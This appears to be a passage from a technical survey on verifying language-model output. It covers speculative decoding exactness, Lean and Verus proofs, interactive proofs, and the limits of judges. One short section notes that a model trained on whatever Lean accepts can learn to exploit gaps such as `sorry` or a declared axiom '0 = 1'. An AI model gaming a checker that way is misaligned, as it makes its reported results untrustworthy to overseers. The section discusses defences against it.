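Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a speculative decoding system that its developers call strictly lossless. With greedy decoding on 1,190 prompts, its output matched the target model's exactly for 45% of them in bfloat16, 87% in a 16-bit format with more significant bits, and 100% in float32. In bfloat16, 88% of the English grammar corrections matched but only 11% of the English poems, where many words fit almost equally well. In one grammar correction, the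 only change was from "create damage" to "cause damage". Scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests showed no systematic loss.

Batching can also change a model's output. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran a small model on 150 prompts and compared each output with plain decoding of one token at a time. Checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 60% of the outputs, and processing four prompts together without drafts changed 69%. A busy server that batches requests may therefore not reproduce the target model's single-request output, even with speculative decoding switched off.

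Khan and R also tried to restore exactness with a fallback. Whenever the top two tokens were close, the system discarded the drafted choice and ran the target model on a single position. This only reduced the number of outputs that differed from 61 to 58 out of 100, because the single-position pass reused stored intermediate values that already contained rounding differences from earlier multi-token passes. Recomputing those values one token at a time before each fallback removed every difference, but the setting that did this with the fewest passes still needed 3.55 per token, compared with one for plain decoding.

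A more practical remedy is to give every pass the same width, filling unused positions with dummy tokens. Decoding with and without drafts then produced the same text on all 100 prompts, and decoding with drafts took 0.75 passes per token. Both outputs still differed from one-token-at-a-time decoding on 66 prompts. The user's text therefore doesn't depend on the drafts, provided that fixed-width decoding is the reference.

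Rounding can also hide programming errors. When a server checks drafts for several requests together, it accepts a different number of tokens for each and has to keep their positions aligned. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that two existing implementations failed to do this and produced corrupted text. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports matches of 90% to 96% and attributes the mismatches to bfloat16. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison in float32 would test it.

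### Looser acceptance rules

The exact rule's acceptance rate cannot exceed the overlap between the two models' distributions, so developers who want more speed have loosened the rule. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the distribution that several of these looser rules actually sample from. The looser rules give the following results on the Canberra example.

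| Rule | Acceptance rate | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interpolation: replace p with the average of p and q | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lenience: accept with probability min(1, p/(0.8q)) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Allowed set: accept any token with at least half of the highest p | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The allowed-set rule accepts both tokens, so the output follows the draft model. This improves the answer here only because the draft model happens to be more accurate about the capital. Usually the target model is more accurate, and moving towards the draft model makes the text worse.

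Leviathan and his co-authors introduced lenience, and many variants have followed. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the test a tolerance that depends on how uncertain the target model is. Judge Decoding (2025) trains a small classifier on the target model's internal values to decide whether a drafted token is good enough, as *When, What, and How* (2025) explains.

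Papers that propose allowed-set rules often report no loss of quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* attributes this to an unfair comparison. Removing improbable tokens from the target model's choices improves its scores even without such a rule, so a fair baseline should also remove them. On a set of competition mathematics problems, plain EAGLE-3 with an eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.2%, an allowed-set rule called SpecCascade scored 76.2%, and exact checking with the same tokens removed scored 76.9%. Another such rule, typical acceptance, was 16% faster than its own fair baseline but scored 69.8%, compared with the baseline's 76.1%.

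Accepting more tokens per pass may not save time. The exact rule does not change the expected length of the output, but a looser rule can make outputs longer. Wang and colleagues tested five rules in 360 combinations of models, tasks and rules. At the loosest settings, each pass produced 1.34 times as many tokens on average, but the outputs were 1.54 times as long. The median number of passes fell by only 7%, and 114 combinations needed more passes than the exact rule. The looser rules had accepted tokens to which the target model assigned low probability, and much of the extra length was reasoning before the answer. Some runs reached their token limit before giving an answer.

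Accuracy fell by at least two percentage points in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a graded answer. Three of the five rules lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points on average. In the most extreme case, a coding test, one rule cut the number of passes by 56% but lowered accuracy from 58% to 2%. The most cautious rule cut passes by 14% on average and lowered accuracy by only half a point. These tests drew tokens at a fairly random setting. When Wang and colleagues used the less random setting recommended for one model, three of the rules stopped lengthening answers on two tasks.

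Learned judges can also offer a good trade-off between speed and accuracy, but this depends on their training data. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a judge trained mostly on mathematics gave an average accuracy of 83% on the mathematics problems, compared with 64% for a judge trained mostly on code. The judge trained mostly on code also did worse on programming, with 58% against 77%.

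Lenience still gives a weak guarantee that no token becomes more than 1/ℓ times as probable as under the target model, where ℓ is the factor in the rule (0.8 in the table). In tests on programming problems, this cap alone kept accuracy close to that of the exact rule, but it also limited the speedup. The cap holds for any draft model, but it applies to each token separately, so the bound multiplies over a text. With ℓ = 0.8, a given 100-token text could become up to 1.25¹⁰⁰ (about five billion) times as probable as under the target model.

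## Proofs and programs written by language models and checked by machine

The acceptance rule in speculative decoding doesn't prevent the target model from writing a false sentence. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check. If a language model writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. This also works for code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.

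### How Lean checks a proof

*Lean* is a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in an exact notation. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof is a piece of data of that type. To check a proof, a part of Lean called the *kernel* computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

To prove in Lean that "A and B" implies "B and A", a model can take a proof h of "A and B" and write the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. The kernel checks that h.right proves B and h.left proves A, so the pair proves "B and A" and the kernel accepts it. If the model writes ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the pair proves "A and B", which does not match the required conclusion, so the kernel rejects it.

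A research-level proof can need an enormous number of such steps. Mathematicians and language models therefore write short commands called *tactics*, which are programs that each build part of the detailed proof. Tactics may contain bugs, but the kernel checks every proof in the same way, whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced it. In the terms of the first section, the model is the predictor, the proof is a certificate and the kernel is the checker.

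### When the search finds no proof

Most systems in earlier sections could fall back on a classical solver. Mathematics in general has no such solver, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is true. A program could check every possible proof, starting with the shortest, but it would run forever if no proof existed, and usually far too long if one did. Some narrow kinds of statement, such as those about systems of linear inequalities, have complete decision procedures. For other statements, a system that runs out of time has to abstain.

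Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes formal proofs that Lean checks. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and learning from the attempts that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems returned no proof for the other two problems, both in combinatorics.

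A year later, an OpenAI model solved five of six problems in ordinary prose, as graded by former medallists, and gave no answer to the sixth. Members of the team told Scientific American that this was a step towards fewer made-up answers. But the model itself had to detect that it had failed, and nothing guarantees that it will do so next time. A system that checks proofs with a kernel abstains whenever no proof passes.

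Without a kernel to check a proof, experts have to check it. In February 2026, OpenAI published prose attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some credible-looking submissions to the challenge almost as soon as the official answers came out.

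### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. On 6 October it released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, alternative proofs and consequences. The model that generated the manuscripts had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

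Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Anyone can run Lean to confirm that a formal statement has a proof. Readers have only the manuscript for the other results, and OpenAI warned that some of these could have problems.

Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos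 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A complete Lean proof could not have contained a sign error that broke the argument, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that depended on it.

Reviews by mathematicians have been slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

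Formalising a result need not take longer than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, still calls the problem only "apparently" solved and wants the proof reviewed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

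A Lean proof also does not guarantee that a result is new, important or readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so that every division has a value. The statement "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but it can be proved in Lean by taking x = 0.

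Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. "Every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square" is true because no such number exists. If someone formalises a theorem and accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, a model can prove it without using any of the intended mathematics.

Such mismatches have affected published results. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2022), one participant pointed out that a formal version of a 1961 olympiad problem was weaker than the original. Another had read in papers that language models had solved olympiad problems, and had wrongly assumed that these were the original problems.

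Programs have the same gap. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Like the sorting checker in the first section, the specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

### Why tests are weaker than verification

Programmers usually check code with tests, which compare its output with the expected output on a few chosen inputs. A test suite is an unsound check that a program is correct on every input, because an incorrect program can pass it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows three tests for a sorting function, on the lists [1, 2, 3], [] and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program can pass all three without sorting anything if it returns the stored answer [1, 2, 2, 3] for the last list and returns every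 other list unchanged.

Verification covers all inputs at once. Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, takes a program with a *precondition*, which defines the allowed inputs, and a *postcondition*, which the result must satisfy. The programmer or model also supplies hints such as *loop invariants*, facts that hold before and after every iteration of a loop. Verus turns these into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver, which looks for a counterexample to each.

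Here is a program that should add up the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 0 and total = 0. While i < n, it increases i by 1 and then adds i to the total. The postcondition is total = n(n + 1)/2, and a suitable invariant is "i ≤ n and total = i(i + 1)/2". Verus has to establish three things:

- The invariant holds at the start, since 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0 × 1/2.
- Each round preserves it. If i < n and the total is i(i + 1)/2, the new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
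- It gives the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when i ≥ n, and the invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n and the total is n(n + 1)/2.

If a model leaves "i ≤ n" out of the invariant, the last step fails because the solver cannot rule out that i is larger than n. Verus, which is sound but incomplete, then rejects the program even though the program is correct.

Verus also checks that each number fits in its integer type. A 32-bit unsigned integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295, and the total exceeds this once n reaches 92,682. Tests with small values of n would all pass. Verus rejects the program unless the precondition limits n or the program uses a larger integer type.

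### Training a model on verified programs

Wilf and colleagues used feedback from Verus for training. One model proposes new specifications, and another, the solver, writes programs and proofs for them. Verus checks each attempt, and the solver trains only on those that pass. The share of attempts that pass shows how hard each specification is to meet, so the first model can propose specifications of suitable difficulty. Because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, the researchers avoided training methods that would penalise the solver for a rejection.

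The solver was a small model with three billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved in three collections when it could train on their specifications but not on human-written solutions. The baseline, AlphaVerus, uses worked examples in the prompt instead of training.

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, one attempt | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
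| Training without new problems, one attempt | 34.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Training with new problems, one attempt | 65.6 | 36.8 | 19.1 |
| Training with new problems, ten attempts | 80.1 | 53.7 | 25.2 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times compares a score of 36.8% on MBPP with 3.8% for a baseline that training had made worse. The improvement is 5.7 times over AlphaVerus and 3.3 times over a model trained on Dafny2Verus instead, which scored 11.0%.

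The last row matters most to a user, because a system can keep generating programs until Verus accepts one. If it had only tests for choosing among ten attempts, it might pick a wrong program that passed them. Even with ten attempts, the system has no answer for three quarters of the HumanEval problems.

The guarantee still depends on the specification. To illustrate verification, Wilf and colleagues use a sorting function whose postcondition is that the vector is sorted. A function that returned an empty vector would also satisfy this postcondition as they describe it. They filter the specifications that the first model proposes, but only for validity, and a valid specification can still require too little.

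### Specifications written by models

A language model could also write the specifications if people find them hard to write. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. For each problem, they gave the model a description in words and a correct program, and asked it to write a specification for Rocq, another proof assistant.

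In one problem, sort_third, the program must sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on and leave the others in place. The human-written specification has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the chosen positions are in order. Without the first condition, a program could return [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] for the input [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] and still meet the specification. The correct output is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5].

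Proving that two specifications are equivalent is hard, so Yang and colleagues test each specification on concrete cases. Each problem has about 756 correct input-output pairs, and a language model has to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts every one. They also made ten wrong pairs per problem by running deliberately altered programs. A specification fails if the model can prove that it accepts any of these wrong pairs.

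The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed both tests, or 28% of the 164. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote two. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The 28% probably understates the quality of the specifications. Given specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164, or 30%. Many failures therefore come from missing proofs, so Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive. The test can also pass a specification that allows too much, because it accepts a model's judgment that the specification rejects a wrong pair without requiring a proof. A specification that handles every tested case correctly may still be wrong on another input.

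### Splitting a hardware proof into easier parts

When the specification is fixed, a model can also help by finding an easier way to prove it. Chip designers need to know that a secret, such as an encryption key, has no effect on anything an attacker can observe, including timing. In the standard method, an automatic prover takes two copies of the circuit with the same public inputs but different secrets, and tries to prove that their observable outputs always agree. It looks for an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every clock cycle, and implies that the outputs agree. For realistic circuits, this search can take hours or never finish.

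*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose how to change the proof. The model can use either or both of two methods.

The first method replaces a complicated part of the circuit with a simple summary. For example, a *masked* circuit stores a secret bit as two random-looking bits whose exclusive-or is the secret, so 1 becomes either (0, 1) or (1, 0). A masked multiplier is complicated inside, but the proof may need only the rule that its two output bits combine to the correct product. The prover first shows that the real multiplier follows this rule. It then replaces the multiplier with a summary that can output anything the rule allows, and proves that the rest of the circuit does not leak the secret. Because the summary can produce every output the real multiplier can, the real circuit does not leak the secret either.

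The second method adds a fact that the induction needs. Suppose each copy of the circuit counts clock cycles and sends a "done" signal when its counter reaches 10. The prover must show that the two signals always agree. Induction on this claim alone fails because, if the counters were at 9 and 5, both signals would be off but one would turn on in the next cycle. The model can propose the extra claim that the counters are always equal. The prover then has to prove both claims together, so a false proposal only makes the proof fail.

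The table gives the solver's time for the original proof and for the version that the system accepted.

| Circuit | Method | Original proof | New proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | Summary | 39.3 s | 0.84 s |
| Floating-point divider | Summary | 281 s | 7.1 s |
| Masked adder | Summary | 1,224 s | 2.0 s |
| Step of the Keccak hash | Summary | 1,459 s | 59 s |
| PicoRV32 processor | Added fact | 212 s | 57.7 s |
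| Ibex processor | Added fact | over 12 hours | 55.8 s |
| HMAC unit, first property | Added fact | 502 s | 21.7 s |
| HMAC unit, second property | Added fact | 8,020 s | 26.0 s |
| Small cipher | Both | over 12 hours | 13.8 s |

On the small cipher, either method alone still ran into the 12-hour limit.

The paper's headline speedup of 603 times is for the masked adder. It excludes the language model's time, which averaged about 25 seconds per attempt, and the typical case needed one to four attempts. With one attempt included, the speedup is about 45 times for the adder and only 1.5 times for the masked multiplier. Dai and colleagues say an attempt takes 0.2% of the average original runtime, but the two unfinished proofs account for 88% of that average. The method helps most with proofs that would otherwise not finish.

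In a test with a weaker model, three of nine first proposals picked the wrong part of the circuit or the wrong signals. The model corrected all three after the system reported why each had failed. If a proof with a summary fails, the circuit may still be safe, because the summary can allow behaviour that the real part never shows. The system then tries again, and returns no verdict if it runs out of attempts.

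The model also writes some of the files that set up the proof. If these files contained contradictory assumptions, anything would be provable, so a controller program rejects new assumptions and changes to the original property. The prover must also find counterexamples to a deliberately false law and to a circuit with a deliberate leak, and it did so in every accepted case. These controls catch particular mistakes in the setup, but they do not prove that the controller and the prover are free of bugs.

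### A neural network as the certificate

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues give the network a larger role by making it part of the proof. Their system must show that a circuit never does something bad and that it eventually does something good.

In their example, a six-bit counter starts at 0 and increases by 1 each cycle. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b is on when it equals 60. The property to prove is that a stays on until b comes on. The proof needs a set of states that contains the starting state and that the circuit never leaves, like the recoverable set for a controller. To show that b eventually comes on, the proof also needs a *rank*, a whole number that keeps decreasing until then. Here the rank can be 61 minus the counter, which falls from 61 to 1 as the counter goes from 0 to 60.

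For larger circuits, a small network computes the rank, and the set consists of the states whose rank is below a learned threshold. An exact solver checks the conditions for every possible transition, so the proof does not depend on how the network was trained. If the solver finds a transition that breaks a condition, the system adds it to the training data and retrains the network. If no network of the current size fits the data, the system tries larger ones up to a limit, then stops without an answer.

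Giacobbe and colleagues built a suite of 634 tasks and compared their method with the fastest existing tool on each. For properties that combine both kinds of requirement, their method was faster on 61% of tasks and at least 100 times faster on 43%. It had no advantage for properties that only rule out bad events, where every method solved 80% of the tasks in under a second.

### Interactive proofs

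The checks described so far read a finished certificate. In an *interactive proof*, the checker instead sends random questions to the prover and accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability. This works for some problems that have no known short certificate.

One such problem is to show that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its vertex names and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, the shuffled graph contains no information about the choice, so any prover is right with probability 1/2. After 23 rounds, a false claim survives with probability 1/2²³, about one in 8.4 million.

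As with Freivalds' test for matrix products, the prover must not see the checker's random choices in advance. Retries also matter more than they do with Lean, where no number of attempts makes a false statement provable. If the error probability is 1/2²³ per session, the checker would accept a false claim at least once in a million fresh sessions with a probability of up to 11%. A system that allows retries therefore needs more rounds per session or a limit on the number of sessions.

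In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), Shu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten language models as provers. Their benchmark has 100 cases: 36 with ordinary certificates, 40 with several rounds of questions, and 24 that use practical tools such as Lean. The checkers accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2²³. Each model ran as an agent that could write and run code.

| Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
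|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificates (36) | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds (40) | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Practical tools (24) | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Total (100) | 62.0 | 41.3 |

These are averages over three runs. On the cases with several rounds, Sol chose a correct method but still failed in eight, and Terra did so in seven. Sol made mistakes with the protocol or the tools in 44% of its failed runs, and Terra in 58%.

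Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure how often an agent can convince a sound checker, not whether it could get a false claim accepted. The mathematics of each protocol limits false acceptances. Sol's score may be higher because the researchers kept only cases that Sol could solve when given the reference solution.

### What has to be trusted

A Lean file that compiles without errors can still fail to prove what its author claims. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses several gaps:

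- The command `sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning.
- A file can declare new axioms. If a model adds "0 = 1" as an axiom, it can prove any statement at all.
- The command `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.
- The formal statement may differ from the one in the paper.

Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's ten proofs from August contain no `sorry` and concluded that every step is fully verified. That conclusion also requires checking the axioms each theorem depends on, which Lean can list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

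Training a model on whatever Lean accepts rewards it for finding such gaps, even if no one intended this. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and comparing the finished proofs with them, using the tools SafeVerify and Comparator. People then have to read only the statements and the definitions used in them, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

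Definitions need the same care, because a mistake in one affects every theorem that uses it. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* is a library of formal mathematics written entirely by AI systems. People direct and review the plans, and contributions go through adversarial review.

The kernel can have bugs too. In 2020, developers of Coq (now Rocq) wrote that people had found about one critical bug in its kernel per year. Such a bug could let someone prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. The remedy is to check the same proof with a second kernel, written independently by other programmers. A false proof would then pass only if both kernels had bugs that let it through. This is much less likely, although two teams can misread the same rule in the same way.

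Verified programs depend on more software than Lean proofs do. Verus relies on an automatic solver, whose answers other checkers can certify, as the first section described. Verus also proves facts about the source code, but the computer runs the compiled code, so a compiler bug can make a verified program give a wrong result.

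## Open-ended answers and the limits of checking

Lean can check a proof because the theorem has an exact statement and its truth doesn't change over time. Essays, news and advice usually lack at least one of these features. Sound checkers still exist for parts of such answers, and statistical methods can limit how often a whole answer is wrong.

### Four obstacles

Some outputs have no agreed specification. Suppose a student asks for a good essay on the causes of the First World War. A checker can confirm that the essay has 800 to 1,000 words and cites three sources, but a dull essay full of mistakes can meet both conditions. Two competent teachers may give the same essay different marks, so no checker can be called sound until someone defines which essays count as good.

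Other answers depend on facts that are not available to the checker. For example, everyone agrees on what would make "The museum is open today" true, but no computation on the sentence alone can determine whether it is true.

Some exact questions have no algorithm that always answers them correctly. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, establishes this for every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. One such property is adding two numbers correctly. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then returns the sum of its two inputs. The new program adds correctly exactly when Q finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program adds correctly could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

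The theorem still allows sound checkers like Verus, which reject some correct programs. It also doesn't apply to some narrower questions, such as whether a program adds any two 32-bit numbers within 1,000 steps. A checker could answer that by trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, though this would take far too long in practice.

A system may also have no classical procedure to fall back on. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and a checker finds that the model's answer cites a law that doesn't exist. No classical program computes correct legal advice, so the system has to abstain or pass the question to a lawyer, who can also be wrong. Mathematics can lack a fallback too, but Lean's kernel at least ensures that every proof the system returns is valid. There is no such checker for a legal answer as a whole.

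### Why text alone cannot establish a fact

Suppose a model answers the same question with "The museum is open today" on two days. The museum is open on Tuesday, but a burst pipe has closed it on Wednesday. A checker that receives only the question and the answer gets the same input on both days, so it gives the same verdict. It must therefore either accept a false answer on Wednesday or reject a true one on Tuesday.

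Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help. If it accepts with probability p, it does so on both days, so it accepts the falsehood with probability p and rejects the truth with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities always add up to 1. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so replacing the checker with a more capable language model makes no difference.

A sound checker without other information must therefore reject every sentence that is false in some situation consistent with its input. Theorems pass because they are true in every such situation. For other claims, the checker can rely only on what usually happens. If the museum opens on 350 days a year, a checker that always accepts is right on 96% of days, but this guarantee is statistical and fails every day the museum is closed.

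### Evidence moves the trust elsewhere

A checker can reject more false claims if it has evidence. Suppose it also receives the date and the museum's web page, which says that the museum opens every day except Monday. It can now reject the claim on Mondays. But the page is the same on the Wednesday with the burst pipe, so the two-situations argument also applies to the sentence and the page together. The checker can establish that the page supports the claim, but the claim may still be false if the page is inaccurate or out of date.

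A digital signature on the page would prove who published it, but not that its contents are true. Using several independent sources reduces the risk of error, but ten news sites that copy one agency report can all repeat its mistake. The safety guarantee for a learned controller similarly depends on its sensors being accurate.

Many language systems now look up documents before they answer, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such systems and assumes that the search always finds enough material to answer the question. The material for each biography is the person's Wikipedia page. Another language model wrote the background material for the mathematics problems, so an error in it could count as support for a wrong answer.

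Deciding whether a page supports a claim is also hard. If the claim paraphrases the page, a program cannot decide this by comparing words. Chen and colleagues use learned models for this step, and nobody has proved that those models are sound.

### Checking the parts that have a specification

Even if no checker covers the whole answer, exact programs can check parts of it. They can confirm that a report has all its required sections, that the sums in an invoice add up, or that a quotation occurs word for word in its source. Each check guarantees only the property it tests, so an invoice that adds up can still use the wrong price, and an exact quotation can still misrepresent its source, as when "the drug works" is taken from "we found no evidence that the drug works".

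Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared such checks with a language model at reviewing *argument graphs*, diagrams that show which statements in a text support or attack others. They took 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs and made 404 damaged copies of the graphs, for example by removing a required field or adding a circle of statements that support one another.

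The language model found between 96% and 100% of each kind of damage in at least one of three runs. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of the correct graphs its result changed between identical runs. A short program found all the damage, flagged no correct graphs and took about a millisecond, compared with 2.8 seconds for the language model. The program's perfect score was expected, because the researchers inserted only errors that it was designed to find.

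The format listed the permitted values for three fields, and a model that wrote new graphs always used them. For the type of argument, the format allowed any text, with only an informal instruction to use a standard classification. In 24 of the 112 new graphs, the model entered types that do not exist in that classification, and the program could not catch them because it had no list to compare them with. Adding a list would catch invented types, but it would not show that a permitted type fits the argument.

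### Translating a question for a solver

Some questions in ordinary language contain a problem that can be stated exactly in logic. A language model can translate the problem into logic, a solver can solve it, and the model can put the result back into words. The solver's answer to the formal problem is sound, but that does not guarantee that either translation is correct.

Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, apply this to rules for text such as e-mail addresses. Three of their rules are:

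- The address contains exactly one "@".
- It does not end with a full stop.
- It has at least one full stop after the "@".

A software tester might want an address that obeys the first rule and breaks the other two, but none exists. Such an address would have to end with a full stop, which would come after the "@", so the address would obey the third rule. A solver can prove that no such address exists once it has the rules in formal notation.

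Now suppose the model mistranslates the third rule as "at least one full stop *before* the '@'". The solver then finds "ab@cd.", which satisfies the first rule and breaks the other two as translated. This correctly answers the formal question but not the one the tester asked. The model can also misreport a correct result. For example, the solver might prove that no address fits the original request, and the model might then report that no address with one "@" can end in a full stop.

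The researchers had language models write both the formal rules and short Python programs that test a proposed string. They ran four models on 340 sets of rules. With these checkers, some models found a valid string more than twice as often as without them. The Python programs passed every test on labelled examples, but those tests can miss errors. The same model may also misread a rule in the same way when writing the answer and the checker. If no answer passes within the permitted number of attempts, the system can still return the one that came closest, but users have to treat it as unchecked.

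### Tests that can prove an error but not correctness

Language models also translate descriptions of planning problems into optimisation models. If the translation is wrong, the solver may find the exact optimum of the wrong problem. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a way to test a translation without a correct version to compare it with. The test changes a number from the description, solves the model again, and checks whether the optimum moves in a direction that the number's role permits.

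Suppose a farmer needs at least 100 units of protein. Feed A costs €2 per kilogram and contains 5 units, while feed B costs €1 and contains 4 units. The shop has at most 20 kg of B. The cheapest mix is 20 kg of B and 4 kg of A, which costs €28. If the shop has 30 kg of B instead, the minimum cost falls to €25. More supply cannot raise the minimum cost, because every earlier mix is still available.

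| Version of the model | Cost with 20 kg of B | Cost with 30 kg of B | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | €28 | €25 | Pass |
| "At least" 20 kg of B instead of "at most" | €25 | €30 | Fail |
| Limit on B left out | €25 | €25 | Pass |
| All costs doubled | €56 | €50 | Pass |

The second version fails the test, which proves it wrong. Passing doesn't prove a version correct, because the third also passes even though its solution has the farmer buy 25 kg of B when the shop has only 20. The fourth gives the right mix but the wrong cost. Li and Hai prove that no test of their kind can detect this error, and that it never changes the best decision.

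Li and Hai call their tests sound because a failure is always justified, but when the set of tests is used as a checker that accepts or rejects models, it is complete and not sound.

Other tests in the set make an activity so expensive that the solver should stop using it, or reduce all requirements to zero, which should bring the cost to zero. None of the tests failed on 326 correct models. An existing method that requires the optimum to change by at least 5% raised false alarms on 54.9% of these models, partly because changing a limit that isn't reached can leave the optimum unchanged. With a human-written formulation to help choose the tests, the set caught 56.1% of errors of five common kinds.

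In practice, nobody has written such a formulation. The detection rate then fell from 44.5% to 29.2% across all the kinds of error tested, and from 42.9% to zero for constraints that the model had left out.

A failed test also proves less in practice, because a language model has to read each number's role from the description. In one experiment, the tests flagged 155 of 562 models that had the right optimal value. Li and Hai examined all 155 flags and traced 119 to misread roles. Of the other flagged models, 5 misused a number and 31 had some other error. A failed test therefore proves only that the model and the extracted roles disagree. Skipping the tests where the model uses a number in a role other than the extracted one cut the 155 flags to 13, but reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

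### How often a learned judge accepts wrong answers

When no exact check exists, developers often ask a language model to judge the answer. Such a judge can be right most of the time even if many of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose 10% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong.

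If only 1% of the answers are right, the judge accepts 9 right ones and 99 wrong ones, and about 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

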